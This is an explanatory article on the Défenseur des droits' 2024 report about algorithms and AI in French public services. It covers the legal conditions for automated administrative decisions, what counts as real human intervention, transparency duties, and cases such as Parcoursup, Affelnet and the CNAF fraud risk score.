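# The Défenseur des droits' 2024 report on algorithms and AI in French public services

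## The report and the law it examines

*Algorithms, AI systems and public services* is a November 2024 report by France's Défenseur des droits (Defender of Rights), the independent authority that defends people in their dealings with public services. It covers individual administrative decisions, which are decisions by a public body about one named person or organisation, such as a tax bill, a benefit award or a school place. Algorithms increasingly make these decisions or help officials make them. French law provides for human intervention and for transparency about the algorithm's part in the result, and the report examines whether these two safeguards work in practice.

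### The institution and its powers

A constitutional revision of 23 July 2008 created the office of the Défenseur des droits by adding Article 71-1 to the French constitution, and an organic law of 29 March 2011 set out the details. It is the only independent administrative authority in the constitution, according to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). Its remit covers the users of public services, children's rights, discrimination and the conduct of the security forces, and was later extended to whistleblowers.

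"Défenseur des droits" is the name of both the institution and the office of its head, who serves a single six-year term and takes instructions from nobody. Claire Hédon, who took office in 2020, held the post when the report appeared. François-Noël Buffet succeeded her on 23 July 2026, according to a press release from the Défenseur des droits (2026).

The Défenseur des droits has strong powers to obtain information but cannot impose a result. The final text of the organic law, the Assemblée nationale's *Projet de loi organique relatif au Défenseur des droits* (2011), requires a body under complaint to let its staff answer questions and to hand over documents on a reasoned request. The body cannot plead secrecy except over national defence, state security and foreign policy, though special rules apply to medical and lawyer-client confidences. If the body does not respond, the Défenseur des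 droits can set a deadline and then ask an urgent-applications judge to order a reply. The office can also inspect premises.

The Défenseur des droits' conclusions are not binding. The office mediates, makes recommendations, and submits observations to courts. Of its 268 decisions in 2025, it counted 120 that submitted observations to courts and 100 that made recommendations. If a body ignores a recommendation, the office can enjoin it to act within a set time, and if it still does not act, the office can publish a special report naming it. In a dispute over an algorithm, a ministry has to explain to the Défenseur des droits how the system handled the complainant's case, but it may decline to change the system. The 2024 report's recommendations are likewise non-binding advice to the government and public bodies.

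### Scope and evidence

The Défenseur des droits addressed the report to the government, Parliament, public officials, associations that help people claim their rights, and users of public services. It follows a 2020 report on automated discrimination, written with the CNIL (France's data protection authority), and a 2021 report on biometric technologies. The 2024 report discusses discrimination only in a short passage on sensitive data, because the institution reserved the topic for later work. The institution also treated algorithms and AI separately from the digitisation of public services, which it says shuts out some 10 million people and which it had covered in reports in 2019 and 2022.

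The report relies mainly on statutes and decrees, rulings of French and European courts, opinions of the CNIL, studies by the Conseil d'État (the highest administrative court, which also advises the government), and scholarship in law and computer science. It also draws on a small number of complaints, including one the institution had investigated in detail, about Affelnet, the system that allocates places in upper secondary schools. The institution did not conduct its own survey for the report or audit any systems. The material can therefore show that law and practice diverged in a particular case, or that the law leaves a question open, but not how often either happens.

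The Défenseur des droits receives few complaints about algorithms, even though they now play a part in so many decisions. The institution says people contest the result they receive rather than the process behind it, because they can't directly see the process, including any automation or bias in it. This is plausible, since someone who never learns that an algorithm was involved has no reason to complain about one. But complaints would also be rare if few people had anything to complain about, and the report contains no data that could distinguish between the two explanations.

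### Algorithms and AI systems

French law does not define an algorithm. The Défenseur des droits borrows its definition from a guide by the CNIL and Cada, the commission that gives non-binding opinions on access to administrative documents. The guide defines an algorithm as a finite and unambiguous sequence of steps that produces a result from a set of inputs. Even a spreadsheet that calculates a person's entitlement to a benefit from fixed criteria meets this definition, as does the program that the tax administration uses to calculate income tax.

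The report divides this broad class into two types. In a *closed algorithm*, people devise and write every instruction, and the program uses only data that its operator has identified in advance. The report's example is Parcoursup, the national platform for admission to higher education; a regulation lists the personal data it may process. In a *learning algorithm*, people specify the result they want and may supply training data, and the program itself generates the operations that produce that result. This type includes deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks with many layers and very large numbers of parameters.

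The report treats learning algorithms as the basis of what people call *AI systems*. It uses the 2024 EU AI Act's definition of the term, which centers on inference. Under the Act, an AI system is a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that infers from its inputs how to generate predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.

Etalab, the state's open-data department, has sorted the uses of algorithms in public services by purpose, and the report reproduces its scheme:

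- applying set rules, as in calculating taxes or granting social benefits;
- matching supply and demand, as in allocating nursery places or places in higher education;
- predicting a risk, as in choosing which taxpayers to check for fraud;
- helping users with their own decisions, as in a website that suggests employers to jobseekers.

Much of this involves no AI in the Act's sense. The English translation obscures this, because one heading refers to the "mainstream use of AI" where the French original, the Défenseur des droits' *Algorithmes, systèmes d'IA et services publics* (2024), has "algorithmisation", a word that covers even a simple benefit calculator. The state also uses newer tools, such as Albert, a generative AI assistant under development since June 2023 that helps officials answer enquiries and find regulations. But the legal questions in the report also arise when a points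 table that a programmer wrote by hand denies someone a school place.

The Défenseur des droits accepts that automation can improve administrative decisions if the administration uses it responsibly and lawfully. A system that can process a lot of data can lead to better-informed decisions. The Défenseur also argues that automating a decision requires the administration to settle its criteria and write them down. For some decisions, such as the allocation of nursery places, those criteria may never have been clear to anyone outside the administration. Written criteria can reduce arbitrariness, and human officials are not always neutral either.

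The Défenseur des droits is concerned first that taxpayers and benefit claimants cannot avoid a system they dislike, whereas a private company's customers can, up to a point, go elsewhere. These algorithms also put laws and regulations into effect, so an error in the code means the law is applied wrongly. With learning systems, even the designers may be unable to follow the logic behind a result. The institution also fears that agencies will deploy such tools chiefly to cut costs and staff.

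### From the ban of 1978 to the exception of 2018

According to the Défenseur des droits, the Data Protection Act of 6 January 1978 prohibited fully automated individual decisions in public services, meaning decisions based solely on an algorithm's output. In its 1977 report on the bill, a Senate committee had warned against automatic processes where a case often calls for nuance, "not to say delicacy". An explicit ban still applies to court decisions that assess a person's behaviour.

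Agencies nevertheless continued to use algorithms to *help* make decisions, and the Digital Republic Act of 7 October 2016 required them to disclose this. The Act's disclosure duties are now part of the Code des relations entre le public et l'administration (CRPA), which governs dealings between the public and the administration. In outline, an agency must tell people that an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, explain more on request, and publish the rules of its main algorithms. These duties apply regardless of how much of the decision the algorithm made.

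In 2018 the government went further and asked Parliament to relax the ban. Its impact assessment argued that human intervention adds nothing to some decisions, such as the calculation of income tax, and that an outright ban hindered mass decisions made under precise rules. Its other example from public finance was the fight against fraud, but detecting fraud is much less mechanical than calculating a tax bill, so the argument about precise rules fits it less well.

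The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect that year, left room for national exceptions of this sort. The law of 20 June 2018 accordingly kept the general prohibition on fully automated decisions that have legal effects on a person or affect them significantly, and carved out individual administrative decisions on four conditions:

1. The public body tells the person that it took the decision by means of an algorithm, and provides the main elements for understanding it.
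2. The public body keeps control of the processing.
3. If the person lodges an administrative appeal, a human being takes part in deciding it.
4. The processing does not use sensitive data, a category that includes health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade union membership and sexual orientation.

The last condition was meant to protect against discrimination, but the Défenseur des droits points out that it does so imperfectly. Sex, family status, place of residence and economic vulnerability are protected grounds in French discrimination law, yet none is sensitive data. A learning algorithm may also use a stand-in for a protected characteristic, such as a purchase that mostly women make.

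The report's example comes from Austria, where the national employment agency introduced a score for jobseekers' employability in 2019. The model lowered the scores of women, people with disabilities and people over 30, and of mothers but not fathers. A French agency that built the same score without the disability variable would seem to satisfy the fourth condition, even if a court found the score discriminatory. Keeping the disability variable might also satisfy it, because the Conseil d'État tends not to treat the mere fact of a disability as health data.

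### Decision 2018-765 DC

Before the law took effect, a group of senators, including François-Noël Buffet, the present Défenseur des droits, referred it to the Conseil constitutionnel (Constitutional Council), which reviews statutes against the constitution. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) records their objections to the exception. They argued that an administration that decides by algorithm alone gives up its power to assess individual situations. They also argued that if the algorithm is self-learning and can revise its own rules, the administration cannot know which rules it has applied and has in effect handed over the power to make regulations. Nor, in their view, could it publish the rules in advance, because they would not yet exist.

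The Conseil rejected the challenge but interpreted the law in a way that addresses part of the objection. It held that the exception allows an agency to assess a person's situation by algorithm only according to rules and criteria that the controller (the body responsible for the processing) has defined beforehand. The agency may apply only the law in force, so it has not given up any rule-making power.

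The Conseil then reviewed the safeguards, which it grouped as three conditions and a general duty of control, and drew two consequences. First, if an agency cannot disclose how an algorithm works without breaching a secret that the CRPA protects, it may not base an individual decision on that algorithm alone. Second, an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the controller's oversight and validation cannot be the sole basis of an individual administrative decision, because the controller must master the processing and its changes well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in an intelligible form, how it handled their case.

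This bar is narrower than a ban on machine learning, and it applies only where the algorithm is the *sole* basis of the decision. A model that engineers train once and then freeze does not rewrite its rules while in use, and an agency could validate each new version before releasing it, though the Conseil did not say what validation has to involve. The duty to explain looks like the bigger obstacle for such a model, because it may be impossible to give a detailed and intelligible account of how a large neural network reached one person's result.

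### Two regimes side by side

Two bodies of law therefore govern transparency, and they cover different ground. The Défenseur des droits sets them out as follows, in simplified form.

| | CRPA | Data protection law (GDPR and the 1978 Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | Partial or full | Duties to explain the logic: full automation, or profiling within Article 22 of the GDPR |
| Personal data | With or without | Only with |
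| Subject of the decision | A person or an organisation | A person |
| Supervision | Cada, for access to documents but not for every transparency duty | CNIL |

If a decision is fully automated and uses personal data, both the CRPA and data protection law apply. If a person's input can change the result, the decision counts as partially automated. In that case, the CRPA duties still apply, but the duties to explain under data protection law generally do not, nor do the bans on basing the decision on sensitive data and on using self-revising algorithms. An agency can therefore gain from classifying a decision as partially automated. In 2021 guidance, the ministries responsible for Parcoursup argued that the GDPR's requirement to inform applicants about the algorithm's logic did not apply because universities' rankings of applicants were not fully automated.

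## When a human has really taken part in a decision

The ministries' argument about Parcoursup holds only if a person takes a real part in ranking applicants. The Défenseur des droits examines such claims by distinguishing control of a whole system from intervention in one person's case.

### Control of the system

People can control a system when they design it, while it runs, and when they test or audit it. For a closed algorithm, people write the rules during design. The Agence de la biomédecine, for example, scores everyone on the waiting list when a heart becomes available for transplant, and regulations require its algorithm to give priority to patients under 18. For a learning algorithm, people choose the objective, the training data and the measures of success, such as the rate of false positives. Once the system is running, staff can look for errors and biases and stop it if it fails.

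The design of an admissions algorithm can change who gets a place. Sciences Po Bordeaux, a political studies institute, recruits through Parcoursup but ranks applicants with its own algorithm instead of the ministry's tool. The ministry's tool uses only the student's grades. The institute's algorithm measures the gap between those grades and the class average, so it disadvantages students from schools that inflate grades. It also favours students from schools in the "Cordées de la Réussite", a scheme that widens access to higher education, and favours grant holders beyond what the legal quota requires.

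In 2023 "Cordées" students made up 19% of the applicants who qualified under the institute's algorithm, compared with 3% under the ministry's tool. Grant holders made up 12% compared with 5%, and students from overseas France 8.5% compared with 3.5%. The first two gaps are at least partly deliberate, because the algorithm explicitly favours those groups. Overseas students get no stated bonus, so their gain probably comes from the comparison with class averages or from overlap with the other two groups. The figures support the designer, Vincent Tiberj, who calls the method "a sociological choice", but they don't show which ranking is fairer.

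A public body can design a system carefully and audit it every year without any official opening an applicant's file. The Défenseur des droits blurs its own distinction between overseeing a system and taking part in an individual decision, because it uses "control", "intervention" and "oversight" almost interchangeably, though the terms come from three different laws (the 1978 Act, the GDPR and the EU AI Act).

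### The test for intervention

The Défenseur des droits counts a decision as partially automated only if an official takes a positive, specific and meaningful action, based on the algorithm's result or alongside it. For example, an official might do the same task as the algorithm and choose between the two results if they differ. Pressing a "confirm" key every time without checking anything does not count.

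The official also needs authority, meaning that the organisation recognises their power to act on the result, and competence, meaning that they have the intellectual and practical means to review it.

In all the report's examples from French practice, a person checks the system's output before anyone acts on it. The CNIL has considered remote exam software that only alerts an invigilator to possible cheating, and a person must then check before anyone confirms the suspicion. In December 2019 the Conseil constitutionnel approved the automated collection of online content to detect tax fraud, because officials would corroborate and add to the results before acting on them.

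Winston Maxwell, a legal scholar, adds two conditions. The reviewer must know how the algorithm works and what its limits are, and must deliberate about the case, including whether it is atypical compared with the system's training data. If these conditions aren't met, the reviewer may only be there to take the blame. The Défenseur des droits borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who has little control over a system but is blamed when it fails.

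### Why officials follow the machine

Even a competent official with full authority may defer to the algorithm. The Défenseur des droits describes three biases that encourage this:

- *Anchoring bias*: an official who sees the system's result at the start struggles to move away from that first impression.
- *Automation bias*: people give the machine's result more credence than their own judgement.
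- *Liability bias*: an official who rejects a recommendation may have to justify this to a manager, whereas one who accepts it does not. A mistake made by following the system also looks less negligent than one made by overruling it.

The liability rules for French officials in this position are unclear, which probably makes following the system look safer still.

The Conseil d'État has called how often people approve a machine's results one of the main signs of automation bias. But a high approval rate doesn't prove that officials are failing to check the results. If an algorithm gets 980 of 1,000 cases right, an official who catches all 20 errors approves 98% of the results, while one who never looks approves 100%. Maxwell proposes programmed "effectiveness tests" of human review. One way to run them would be to insert files with known errors and count how many the official catches.

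The Défenseur des droits also cites the philosophers Jacques Ellul and Günther Anders, who argued that tools shape people's choices before they consciously decide. This is a fair warning against assuming that officials fully control the tools they use, but it is too general to distinguish one administrative decision from another. The biases are more useful because an agency can test for them.

### Parcoursup

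Parcoursup has three stages. Applicants first enter their choices on the national platform. Each institution's admissions board then ranks the applications it receives, often with a local algorithm, either the ministry's tool or one of the board's own. Finally, the national platform matches the rankings with applicants' choices and sends out offers. The dispute over human intervention concerns the second stage.

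The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020*, which one of the report's notes misnumbers as 2020-824, arose from a students' union's challenge to a provision that exempts institutions from the CRPA's ordinary duties to disclose their algorithms. The Conseil held that the admissions procedure is not fully automated, because institutions may choose whether to use an algorithm and can't base a decision solely on one. The admissions board and then the head of the institution must assess each application's merits.

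The Conseil also accepted the reason for the exemption, which was to protect the secrecy of the boards' deliberations. Parliament had considered a board's choice of criteria inseparable from its assessment of each application. Rejected applicants can still ask for the criteria and the academic reasons for the decision. The Conseil added that, after the admissions round, each institution must publish the criteria it used and state how far it relied on algorithms.

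In a written answer to the Assemblée nationale, the government cited this decision as confirmation that the examination of files is not fully automated. But the Conseil was interpreting what the law requires of the boards, not investigating what they do.

The number of applications gives some idea of how closely boards can examine each file. In 2018 Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne University received 14,777 applications for its law degree, and boards had roughly a month to decide. If that month contained 22 working days of seven hours, ten people working full time, with one reader per file, would have had just over six minutes for each. If they could spend only a quarter of their time on the applications, they would have had about a minute and a half. Giving every file ten minutes would have taken 16 people the whole month, working full time.

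This doesn't prove that nobody read the files, because a large enough team could have done it. There is more direct evidence from Paris Descartes University. Senator Jacques Grosperrin told a Senate committee in 2019 that the human work there began after the algorithm's first ranking, when the board looked at about 600 applications from within its sector and the first 100 from outside it. The university received 9,841 applications for law in 2018, so if he was describing that degree, people looked at about 7% of them.

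By the report's test, the remaining rejections were fully automated. The board may have chosen the formula and the cut-off, but that is controlling the system rather than taking part in each decision. The case for keeping deliberations secret is also weaker for these applicants, because the board never discussed them individually, although its discussion of the criteria might still deserve protection. The Défenseur des droits does not accuse the boards of bad faith and describes their task as partly impossible.

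The institution returned to the subject on 18 November 2026, in a report on children's rights in the digital age. According to LCP's *Parcoursup* (2026), an article by the French parliamentary television channel, the institution asked the education and higher education ministries to guarantee effective human intervention in school allocation and to ensure that local algorithms' criteria are actually published. It also asked them to abolish an applicant's school of origin as a criterion. Depending on its wording, such a ban could also cover Sciences Po Bordeaux's preference for "Cordées" schools, which was meant to widen access.

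After weeks of protests in lycées (upper secondary schools), LCP also reported that a new platform will replace Parcoursup for the 2028 round. A new platform would not by itself give boards more time to read files.

### Affelnet

Hundreds of thousands of pupils a year apply for lycée places through Affelnet. Each regional education authority uses an algorithm that awards points for factors such as the family's order of preference and the pupil's school results. By law, the regional director of education assigns the places with the help of a committee, so people with the authority to intervene should be involved.

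In 2021 one pupil got none of her choices in Affelnet's first round. Her parents were astonished, given her grades, and asked to see the information behind the decision. Her points sheet showed 0.000 for school assessments. The authority then corrected the error. The Défenseur des droits investigated and gave its conclusions in decision 2023-140 of 26 June 2023.

The authority explained that a score of zero could mean a pupil was exempt or absent. The Défenseur des droits replied that this was so unusual that someone should have checked it. The authority also gave no information about the committee's involvement or any opinions its members had expressed. The Défenseur des droits concluded that the decision had been entirely automatic, and that decisions in the procedure "may have been and still are" fully automated on a massive scale, at least for some pupils.

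The evidence for the first conclusion is good, though indirect. A zero for a pupil with normal grades is about the easiest error to spot, so if the committee missed it, its members probably weren't reviewing individual files in that round. The same reasoning applies to other pupils that authority handled the same way. Smaller errors would also be much harder for parents to notice.

One case isn't enough to support the second conclusion or to show how many pupils are affected. Committees in other regions may work differently, and even this one may have examined some files and missed hers. The case does justify an inquiry, in which the Défenseur des droits could use its investigative powers to ask each authority for its committee's minutes and the number of assignments the committee changed.

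### When a score is itself a decision

Both cases assume that the decision comes at the end, when an official accepts or rejects the algorithm's output. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that it can come earlier, in case C-634/21 on the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. SCHUFA calculated a probability that reflected a person's creditworthiness and sent it to a bank, which decided whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the score plays a determining role in whether the person gets credit.

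The Court wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the score would be treated as preparation and the rules on automated decisions would not cover it, even though the bank relied heavily on it.

For French agencies, this means adding an official at the end of the process may not be enough to count as human participation. A ranking by a Parcoursup algorithm could itself be a decision if the board relies heavily on it. The ranking could still be lawful, but only if the agency met the four conditions of the 2018 exception. It is still open to argument how heavily an official must rely on a score before the score's role becomes "determining".

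A case before the Conseil d'État is testing this point in France. It concerns the risk score that CNAF, the national family allowance fund, uses to target checks on recipients. The digital rights association La Quadrature du Net (2026) and other organisations argue that the score breaches Article 22, and they were still filing arguments in February 2026. A working group of CNAF's own ethics committee had already noted a real risk that, if the score proved decisive, the process would count as automated even though a person was involved.

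### Two ways to draw the line

The Défenseur des droits first recommends binding criteria for human intervention. Before deploying a system, an agency would specify when an official steps in, whether the official checks accuracy or exercises discretion, and what the official considers besides the algorithm's output. It would also set aside the time and staff this requires. The Conseil d'État suggested a non-binding instrument on the subject in 2014, but nobody had put that suggestion into effect by the time of the report.

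If there are no such criteria, the report's fallback is a test from the legal scholar Liane Huttner that is applied to the result instead of the official. A result is "directly applicable" if it is clear (nobody has to interpret it), precise (detailed and fitted to the situation) and complete (it leaves no room for discretion). A decision based on such a result would automatically fall under the rules for full automation.

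If Affelnet's output assigns a named pupil to a particular lycée, it is clear, precise and complete, so the decision would count as fully automated even if a committee signed it off. By contrast, an alert from exam-monitoring software still leaves an invigilator to decide whether the candidate cheated. The classification also depends on how the output is used. A Parcoursup ranking would be directly applicable if the board forwarded it unchanged, but not if the board used it only to decide which files to read first.

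An agency can apply Huttner's test in advance, without reconstructing what an official was thinking. But the test would classify a decision as fully automated even when an official had carefully reviewed a complete result, which gives agencies less reason to have officials review results carefully. It may also miss cases that the SCHUFA ruling covers. A probability of default is not a complete lending decision if the bank keeps some discretion, yet it can still play a determining role. French law could adopt Huttner's test alongside the EU rule, but not in place of it.

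### The problem of sensitive data

More decisions would count as fully automated under either a strict reading of human intervention or Huttner's test, and the ban on using sensitive data would then apply to them. This could affect much of the social sector, where information about disability is common.

The report's example of partial automation is the disability compensation benefit, which local authorities use algorithms to help calculate. If the program produces a final amount that an official only has to approve, the result is directly applicable. The Conseil d'État's leniency about the bare fact of a disability may not help, because assessing this benefit is likely to require details of the disability's type and severity. The authority might then have to stop using the program or have officials redo the calculation, so a rule intended to protect disabled people could make them wait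 longer for their money.

The Court of Justice has tended to interpret sensitive data broadly, including data that reveal a sensitive characteristic only indirectly. The Défenseur des droits therefore asks the European Data Protection Board, which promotes consistent application of the GDPR, for clear guidelines on the definition. It also wants people to consider whether the ban on processing such data is a suitable response to the risk of discrimination.

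The Board could issue guidelines to clarify for agencies which data the ban covers, but it cannot repeal a condition in a French statute. The GDPR allows automated decisions to use sensitive data for reasons of substantial public interest if there is a legal basis and suitable safeguards, so Parliament has some room to relax the ban for benefits like this one. It is unclear whether the Board or the CNIL has acted on the report's concerns since 2024.

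### Review on appeal

An administrative appeal must involve a human, however the first decision is classified. For a fully automated decision such as an income tax bill, an appeal may be the first time anyone looks at the person's case.

The Défenseur des droits gives this safeguard only a few lines, saying that appeals require special attention from the authorities but don't involve mass processing and need no particular comment for now. This is too brief, because the biases it describes can affect appeals too. An official who reruns the same program on the same data will get the same answer, and one who starts from the original decision may give it too much weight. In the Affelnet case, rerunning the program would have reproduced the rejection, and only a comparison with the pupil's actual grades would have revealed the zero.

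## What the administration must disclose and how a decision can be contested

The zero in the Affelnet case was discovered because the pupil's parents asked for the information behind the decision. Under the CRPA, anyone who receives an individual administrative decision made with the help of an algorithm has the right to request this information. The CRPA also requires public bodies to disclose some information to the public.

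### The duties, step by step

In an invented example, a city with 400 staff pays a monthly heating grant. The grant is €100, minus 10% of household income above €1,000, plus €15 for each child up to the age of 20. Nadia has a household income of €1,600 and two children, aged 8 and 19, so she should receive €100 − €60 + €30 = €70, but the city awards her €55.

Under Article L. 311-3-1, the decision must state explicitly that the city used an algorithm and that Nadia can ask for more information. From her letter she learns that a program was involved, but not how it calculated the €55.

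**Information on request (Article R. 311-3-1-2).** If Nadia asks, the city owes her four items in an intelligible form:

1. the degree and manner of the algorithm's contribution: the program calculates the amount and an official checks the file before signing;
2. the data and their sources: an income of €1,600, from the tax administration, and children aged 8 and 19, from the family allowance fund;
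3. the parameters and weights applied to her: the 10% rate, and €15 for one child;
4. the operations carried out: 100 − 60 + 15 = 55.

She can now see that the program counted only one of her children.

Under Article L. 312-1-3, bodies with more than 50 full-time-equivalent staff must publish online the rules of the main algorithms they use for individual decisions. The city's website should therefore give the formula and the age limit of 20. Nadia can work out from these that the city owes her another €15 a month.

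Anyone can request source code under the CRPA's general right of access because it is an administrative document (Article L. 300-2 defines the documents covered). An association reads the city's code and finds that the program stops counting children at 18. The error affects every family with a child of 19 or 20, which the association could not have learned from Nadia's file alone. Anyone can use the same right to request other documents, such as an evaluation of the system.

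If the city had fully automated the decision, data protection law would also require it to tell Nadia about the logic and consequences of the processing, even if she didn't ask.

Agencies that use a learning algorithm find it much harder to supply the parameters and weights. Winston Maxwell, whom the Défenseur des droits cites, thinks the exact weights will remain unclear, because the available methods only estimate how much each factor counted. Even a full list of the numbers inside a neural network wouldn't show an applicant how much their income mattered. The Défenseur des droits infers that the limits on self-revising algorithms could extend to partially automated decisions, and asks the government to determine which systems can meet the CRPA's requirements. That inference is open to dispute, since the decree requires weights only "where applicable".

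### What agencies can withhold

None of these duties requires the administration to disclose secrets that the CRPA protects, including those concerning public security, the security of government information systems, and the investigation and prevention of offences. Cada interprets the exception for information systems strictly and expects an agency to demonstrate the risk with detailed information. Special laws can add exemptions, as they do for the admissions boards in Parcoursup.

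Privacy can also block disclosure. The Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, developed a tool that removes names from published judgments. Cada opposed releasing the tool's trained models because someone might use them to recover the names.

Suppliers' intellectual property is a third obstacle. According to the Conseil d'État, an agency can release code owned by a private company only with that company's consent. An agency can therefore lose the ability to disclose its own system when it signs the purchase contract. At a parliamentary inquiry on 17 March 2026, Soizic Pénicaud, co-founder of the public algorithms observatory (ODAP), proposed exploring a requirement for suppliers to hand over source code (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 5*, 2026).

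At the same hearing, Philippe Latombe, a member of parliament, said that Cada had favoured publishing Parcoursup's algorithm but that a court had accepted the administration's security argument. Pénicaud replied that British officials prefer to fix vulnerabilities in code rather than keep the code secret.

### How far agencies comply

The CRPA sets no penalty for a body that fails to publish its rules, and Cada's opinions are not binding. The Défenseur des droits reports that some observers think the publication duty has been a "dead letter" since 2016, with a few exceptions.

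ODAP, an association of volunteers founded in November 2024, tries to fill the gap with an inventory. The 2025 edition, which had seventy contributors, lists 120 systems, while the Dutch inventory that Pénicaud mentioned to the Assemblée nationale lists 1,384. She also said that ODAP had found budget information for only 14 of its 120 systems, mostly in documents such as audit reports and funding applications.

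These figures show how little outsiders can find out, but they do not measure compliance with the CRPA. The law does not require agencies to publish budgets, and ODAP's list includes tools that make no individual decisions, such as transcription software. Calculating a compliance rate would require a list of the bodies and algorithms that the duty covers, and nobody seems to have compiled one.

In the written parliamentary question *Transparence des algorithmes publics*, Paula Forteza asked the health minister how CNAF was applying the duty to provide an explicit statement. Several years later, the Défenseur des droits found in its April 2026 report on benefit fraud, *La lutte contre la fraude aux prestations sociales*, that social security bodies had been late to inform people about algorithms and that some branches still did so incompletely.

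### Routes of recourse

Nadia has five routes, and she would normally start with the city itself:

1. *Request for information.* She asks for the four items, preferably citing Article R. 311-3-1-2, because officials may not recognise a request that leaves it out.
2. *Administrative appeal.* She asks the city to reconsider the amount. If the first decision was fully automated, a human must take part in this one.
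3. *Cada.* If the city refuses to release a document, or doesn't answer within a month, she can ask Cada for an opinion. Cada cannot change her grant, and some of the CRPA's transparency duties are outside its remit.
4. *Administrative court.* The court can order the city to release a document. In a separate claim, it can annul the decision on the grant.
5. *CNIL or the Défenseur des droits.* The CNIL handles breaches of data protection law. The Défenseur des droits can demand an explanation from the city and recommend a correction.

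Nadia would be safer appealing against the amount while her request for documents is pending. People usually have two months to challenge an administrative decision in court. An administrative appeal within that period interrupts the time limit, but a request for documents generally does not, and neither does a complaint to the Défenseur des droits. If she waits a month for the city's reply and then waits for Cada, she may get the formula after losing the right to contest the result.

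### When a missing statement makes a decision void

A decision that does not explicitly state that an algorithm was used is void only if it was fully automated. This rule, in Article 47 of the Data Protection Act, has applied since 1 July 2020. Under the Conseil constitutionnel's 2018 ruling, the administration cannot rely on secrecy as a defence.

If an official actually checked Nadia's file, the decision is partially automated. The city must still include the statement, but the CRPA sets no penalty for omitting it. She could argue that the omission was a procedural defect, but she would have no express rule to rely on. If the official only signed what the program produced, she could argue that the decision was fully automated and therefore void. She would need evidence of what the official did, which the city holds.

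Annulment would not by itself get her the missing €15, because the city could issue the same decision again with the statement added. Annulment would be more useful against a decision that takes something away, such as a demand to repay a benefit. It is unclear whether any court has annulled a decision on this ground.

### The CNAF risk score

The longest-running French dispute over disclosure concerns CNAF's risk score. According to Amnesty International (2024), whose French section is one of the claimants, the score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates the probability that a recipient has been overpaid. CNAF recalculates it every month from data about recipients, their partners and their children. The system covers 32.3 million people, 13.5 million of them children.

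CNAF (2026) describes the model as a decision-support tool for its inspectors. Local funds also select files because of inconsistencies in the data or because of reports from partners and third parties. In 2021 the score led to 254,158 checks, which La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026) puts at about 1.9% of recipient households.

On 15 December 2022, Cada issued an opinion against disclosing the model then in use, reasoning that the variables and their coefficients would reveal how CNAF targets checks and so make fraud easier. It approved disclosing the variables in models CNAF had retired, and CNAF then released parts of some older versions.

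On 15 October 2024, 15 organisations asked the Conseil d'État to annul CNAF's refusal to abandon the score. They argued that the score breached data protection law and discriminated against recipients. The Défenseur des droits submitted observations in October 2025. According to La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), these observations confirmed serious discrimination, but La Quadrature du Net is a party to the case. Ten more organisations joined the case in January 2026.

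CNAF published the source code of its new model on 15 January 2026. Its *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l'algorithme d'appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026) presents the release as part of a new approach to ethics. According to La Quadrature du Net, CNAF was still defending the secrecy of the code in court five days later. The claimants had not yet seen the 2018 model, which their case was originally about and which CNAF used until January 2026. By Cada's reasoning in 2022, CNAF should now be able to release that model too, because it no longer uses it.

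According to the code, the model is a logistic regression, a simple statistical method in which each variable has an odds ratio. A ratio above 1 raises the estimated risk and a ratio below 1 lowers it. The final score is a weighted combination of two calculations, one for months before CNAF began pre-filling recipients' income declarations in March 2025 and one for months after.

In the version for pre-filled declarations, receiving more than €1,400 a month in benefits has an odds ratio of 2.9. For a household that would otherwise have a 10% risk, this would multiply the odds of 1 to 9 by 2.9, raising the risk to about 24%. An income of twice the minimum wage has an odds ratio of 0.4, which would reduce the same 10% risk to about 4%.

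Correcting a pre-filled form can also raise a household's risk score. CNAF (2025) found that reporting an income at least €150 below the pre-filled figure in two or more declarations multiplied the risk of being in the target group by 2.9. It said such corrections were rare and mostly wrong, but an accurate correction would raise the recipient's score too.

The claimants used these ratios in a brief dated 30 January, 15 days after publication. They also found in the code that a variable for children who are students applies only to those over 16, a detail missing from CNAF's explanatory note. This supports the case for releasing code as well as a plain-language summary.

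CNAF's decision to publish a model it was about to use weakens the argument that secrecy was necessary. A household can't easily change some of the variables, such as having a child over 19, to avoid a check. The fear of manipulation is more reasonable for variables that depend on what recipients declare.

The claimants argue that the score is a decision because it plays the determining role that the SCHUFA ruling requires. CNAF gives inspectors lists of files in descending order of score. According to the November 2025 minutes of its ethics committee, which the claimants quote, inspectors check almost all of the files in the top 1%.

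In its defence, as its opponents quote and summarise it, CNAF argues that inspectors don't see the scores themselves, that opening a check doesn't meet the criteria of Article 22, and that only an administrative act can be a decision. The claimants answer that "decision" has its own meaning in EU law, which doesn't depend on what French law counts as an administrative act. They add that if the score had no significant effect on who gets checked, CNAF could not justify processing so much data to produce it.

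The claimants have the stronger argument about the score's influence, at least for the top 1%, because hiding the number from inspectors makes little difference if the list is already sorted by score. It is less clear whether a check affects a person as significantly as the refusal of a loan, since a check may leave the benefit unchanged. The Défenseur des droits notes that recipients often experience checks as opaque and intimidating, and that fear of a fraud accusation may discourage people from claiming at all. These effects would support the claimants' argument that a check is significant.

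CNAF's argument about administrative acts could also backfire. The 2018 French exception authorises automated *individual administrative decisions*, so it might not cover the score if the score is a decision under the GDPR but not an administrative decision in French law.

To support their discrimination claim, the claimants cite CNAF's internal study of the top 5% of scores, which found that single-parent households, especially those headed by women, and households with a non-EU national were over-represented. In November 2025, CNAF's ethics committee heard that the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, had been calling since 2017 for an end to such targeting models. That would mean choosing files at random, or at least justifying the targeting very rigorously.

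In the brief that the claimants quote, CNAF disputes the study's reliability. It also argues that random selection would put different pressure on some groups, and that it needs the variables to calculate benefits anyway. The claimants reply that using family status to work out what someone is owed is different from using it to decide whom to investigate.

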